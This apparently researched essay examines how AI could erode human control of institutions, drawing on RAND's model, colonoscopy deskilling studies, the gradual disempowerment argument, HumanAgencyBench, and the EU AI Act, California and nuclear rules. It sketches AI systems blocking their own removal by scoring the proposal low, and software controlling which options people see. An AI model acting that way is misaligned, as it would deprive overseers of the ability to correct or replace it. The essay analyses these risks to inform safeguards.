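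A group can give up authority and still keep control in this sense. If software awards the foundation's small grants, but the members can tell it to favour villages from next month and the money then goes to villages, the members still set the goal and achieve it. They no longer choose each grant, but they may never have wanted to. Chin and colleagues explicitly don't require direct control over AI systems, as long as people can still get what they care about.

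A group can also lose control without any AI system gaining authority. Suppose fraudsters use AI to send the foundation 50,000 convincing applications for projects that don't exist. The five members still read what they can and vote on every grant, and no software ranks anything for them. But they can no longer reliably find a real clinic to fund. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI can be enough to make people lose control, even without superintelligence. The four questions would miss this case because they test for a change in who decides.

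Control can also differ between levels of an organisation. An officer with a minute to approve a strike may have little control over whether it hits the right building. The president can order a ceasefire whatever Maven ranks first, so the government can still change the goal of the war. It could lose that ability if leaders also came to depend on AI when choosing their goals. Manson says the US military is beginning to try AI on larger questions, such as whether a plan would work, although she doesn't think it will rely on the answers.

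## Whether people can take authority back, and rules that help them

The foundation could drop its ranking software at the next meeting, and courts and governments have already withdrawn benefits systems that harmed people. But in the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, people would want their authority back but be unable to get it. Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why this could happen.

### Three obstacles

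AI systems in control would have to decide to return power to people, and they might not, even if they had no desire for power. The two AI systems with seats on the foundation's committee could help block their own removal just by giving the proposal a low score. Even if people had the chance to take over, they might have lost the skill to do so. And once AI systems were part of many decision-making structures, removing them would be expensive and complicated.

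An AI system can withhold power only if it already has some, but lost skill and the difficulty of removing a system can trap an organisation even when its staff still hold every formal power. Suppose the benefits office, which went from ten officials to two, has to switch off its software. Each of its 1,000 weekly claims takes 24 minutes without software, so two officials can decide 200, and the other 800 join a queue. If hiring and training eight more officials takes 26 weeks, 20,800 claims will be waiting when they start, and a team of ten can only keep up with new ones. With twelve officials, the office would need another two years to clear the queue. The manager still has the authority to switch the software off, but she probably won't use it if she knows how long the delays would last.

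### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared those from the first three months after the introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before.

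According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in the detection rate. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, but this can't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas and their larger share should have raised the rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

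The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors lose clinical skills after using AI. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

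| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss of skill in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a prompt may start searching properly again once she knows no prompt will come.

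The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures, but it included only six doctors.

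The doctors in the colonoscopy studies all kept performing the procedure themselves. But when an office automates routine claims, its officials stop deciding them, and their replacements may never have decided one. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the loss that worries Boudreaux most, in which nobody is left who knows how to do the work.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

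A single office can usually recover by hiring people from elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue from five premises that a whole society could lose the ability to recover.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and that income pays for much of what companies sell.
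2. AI can remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. AI may be able to do the more complex work too.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to pay less attention to their citizens.
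4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that profits from addictive entertainment, for example, could use AI to make it more addictive.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.

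If all five hold, people could eventually lose the power to control resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs. This could look like prosperity for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people's incomes rise while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero.

The fifth premise answers the objection that a healthy institution could correct a failing one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. It could threaten to cut payments in a city that protested. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people from the loss of wages by making them more dependent on the state.

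Culture has a similar weakness. Harmful ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and a community badly damaged by an idea became less able to pass it on. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea no matter how much damage it did. A government could restrict what AI systems publish, but that would give the government more control over what citizens hear.

The third premise seems the most open to doubt. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Institutions built while people were needed may therefore survive after people are no longer needed. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI did nearly everything.

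### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that slows it. He writes that in their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

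Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to organise to defend it. Countries would probably take different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

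People can act before the harm occurs. Jedlička's term "social singularity" describes a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before it exists. If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment, they could force governments to act and keep it from coming true.

Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect, and that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before any unrest. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make it much harder. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people would resist early enough, while governments still needed human police officers and companies still needed human staff.

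Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what AI can do from the power people give it, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

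In a follow-up that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that AI should not be making important decisions or controlling critical systems.

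Slow adoption would not by itself refute Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which is gradual. It would give people more time to respond, but that would help only if they used it. Similarly, jobs controlling AI would protect human authority only if the people in them could recognise and stop a wrong decision. Better evidence would come from what happens to people and institutions as AI takes over more of the work.

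| What to watch | Would support Kulveit and colleagues | Would support their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep people in important decisions | They lose business to rivals that don't | They survive, perhaps because they make fewer costly mistakes |
| Public services that have replaced most of their staff | Complaints and elections change them less than before | Complaints and elections still change them |
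| Limits on AI won by voters or unions | Companies evade them or governments repeal them | They last, and other countries copy them |
| The share of taxes that comes from people's work | It falls, and political rights weaken | It falls without any loss of rights, or doesn't fall |

The last row would be the most direct test of the third premise, but political rights may weaken only years after governments stop needing people's taxes. By then it might be too late to act, so waiting for conclusive evidence is risky.

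### RAND's four recommendations

Moon and Boudreaux recommend four measures that organisations and governments could begin before anyone settles this argument.

Agency evaluations would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options people see. Boudreaux hopes to assess each new model this way, as developers already do for cyberattack and biological risks. But the decisive coalitions depend on how an institution uses the model. The same model could summarise applications for one foundation and award grants for another, so an evaluation would have to test it in a particular role, with particular people and rules.

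Moon and Boudreaux call the minimum human presence for high-stakes decisions a "human participation threshold." This threshold would vary by field, depending on what people would accept as legitimate and how easily they could reverse a mistake.

Such a threshold should also state whether people can reach a decision without AI. On the foundation's committee of three people and two AI systems, a grant needs three votes, so every decisive coalition already includes at least one person, and a rule requiring one person would change nothing. Suppose the rule instead requires two people, and the foundation meets it by raising the quota to four votes. The systems can then no longer pass a grant with only one person's support, but the three people can't pass one by themselves either, so the two systems have a joint veto.

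Long-term monitoring means recording the human share of decisive coalitions every year. This would show that a foundation was giving away one seat every three years, but not that software was shortening the list of applications, so the record should also cover the filtering stage.

Finally, organisations should test whether they could restore human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux say this requires keeping human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and the means for people to deliberate together. The benefits office could switch off its software for one day every three months and record how many claims its officials decide, how many they get wrong, and how long the queue grows. If two officials manage 40 of a day's 200 claims, the office knows it can't do without the software and can estimate how many officials it would need.

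Such a test measures skill but may not preserve it. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Officials would probably learn more if someone told them afterwards which claims they got wrong.

### What HumanAgencyBench measures

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sounds as if it already does what RAND proposes. It tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour towards a user. The researchers had one language model write thousands of requests, kept 500 for each behaviour, and had another model grade the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

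| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
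| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Helping a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall, but scored lowest at avoiding value manipulation. Behaviour also changed sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, so newer models may behave differently again.

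The scores depend on debatable judgements about what helps a person. Someone who wants a quick answer may find clarifying questions annoying, and the 468 people who graded a sample of replies often disagreed. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. Their tests cover only a single reply, but a person may come to depend on an assistant over months.

HumanAgencyBench therefore measures how an assistant treats one person, not who has power in a group. Of the behaviours it tests, deferring important decisions is the closest to decisive authority, but even a model with a perfect score could rank the foundation's applications or close 900 benefit claims a week if an organisation gave it that job. Someone would still have to map the decision to find out whether that had moved authority.

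### Three rules and the mechanisms they miss

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces from street cameras, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

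These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 mainly addresses AI enfranchisement. A minimum score that nobody could override would be hard to reconcile with the power the article gives a person to reverse the output. But apart from the rule on identification, the article doesn't set a minimum number of people or require a person to approve each decision, so it does little to prevent human disenfranchisement. It is also weak against agenda control, because a recruiter can reverse a rejection only if she looks at the application, and Article 14 doesn't require her to read a sample of the rejected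 ones. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions addresses human disenfranchisement more directly. An employer can't let software dismiss someone without a person taking part, but the software can still strongly influence the decision. As with the word "solely" in European privacy law, much depends on what the person involved in the decision has to do.

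A ban on AI-only decisions also leaves agenda control possible. Suppose a warehouse company must dismiss 20 of its 2,000 workers, and software gives a manager the files of the 40 with the lowest productivity scores. She may study all 40 and choose for herself, but the other 1,960 workers are already safe. And she won't learn that a worker on the list was slow because he was training new colleagues unless that is in his file.

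The clearest commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons, though these are political promises rather than enforceable rules. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a commitment rules out both launching without a human decision and giving an AI system a vote on whether to launch.

Requiring a human to make the decision to launch nuclear weapons doesn't prevent AI from determining what a president sees. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. If software had combined the same false report with other data and presented a president with three ways to retaliate, the president would still have had complete control over the launch. America's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review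 went further by promising human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. That promise covers the selection of information and options, but the person involved would still need time and independent information to catch an error.

### What the rules cost

Human involvement takes time and money. If an official had to approve each of the benefits office's 900 routine claims, at 12 minutes each with the software's help, the office would need 180 more hours of work a week, or four and a half more full-time officials. Claimants would also wait longer.

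Rules can also make decisions worse where AI is more accurate. Zhou reports that in 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. A ban on the software might protect doctors' skills, but they would miss more adenomas. The extent of the harm to patients is less certain. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more small growths reduces deaths from cancer.

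Even if the Polish study is right about lost skill, AI could still help patients overall. Suppose doctors' unaided detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, while AI raises the original rate by a fifth, as in the trials, to about 34%. A clinic that used AI in half its examinations would find adenomas in about as many patients as before, and one that used it in every examination would find them in more. But if the software failed, the clinic's doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients than they did before AI was introduced.

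If the clinic did a tenth of its examinations without AI so that doctors could practise, it would find adenomas in about 12 fewer patients per 1,000 than if it always used AI. It might reasonably decide that the practice isn't worth the missed adenomas, particularly if it doesn't preserve the doctors' skill. The benefits office has an easier choice, because its officials can practise on real claims and let the software check their answers before any letter goes out.

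Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. People have a stronger incentive to get round a rule when following it means giving up more value, and countries that accept that loss may fall behind those that don't. This is a good reason to require human review only where it matters most. If 90 of the office's 900 routine claims end in refusal, reviewing only those would take 18 hours a week instead of 180. Some wrong payments would get through, but an official would read the file of everyone about to be refused, and the manager would have much less reason to get round the rule.
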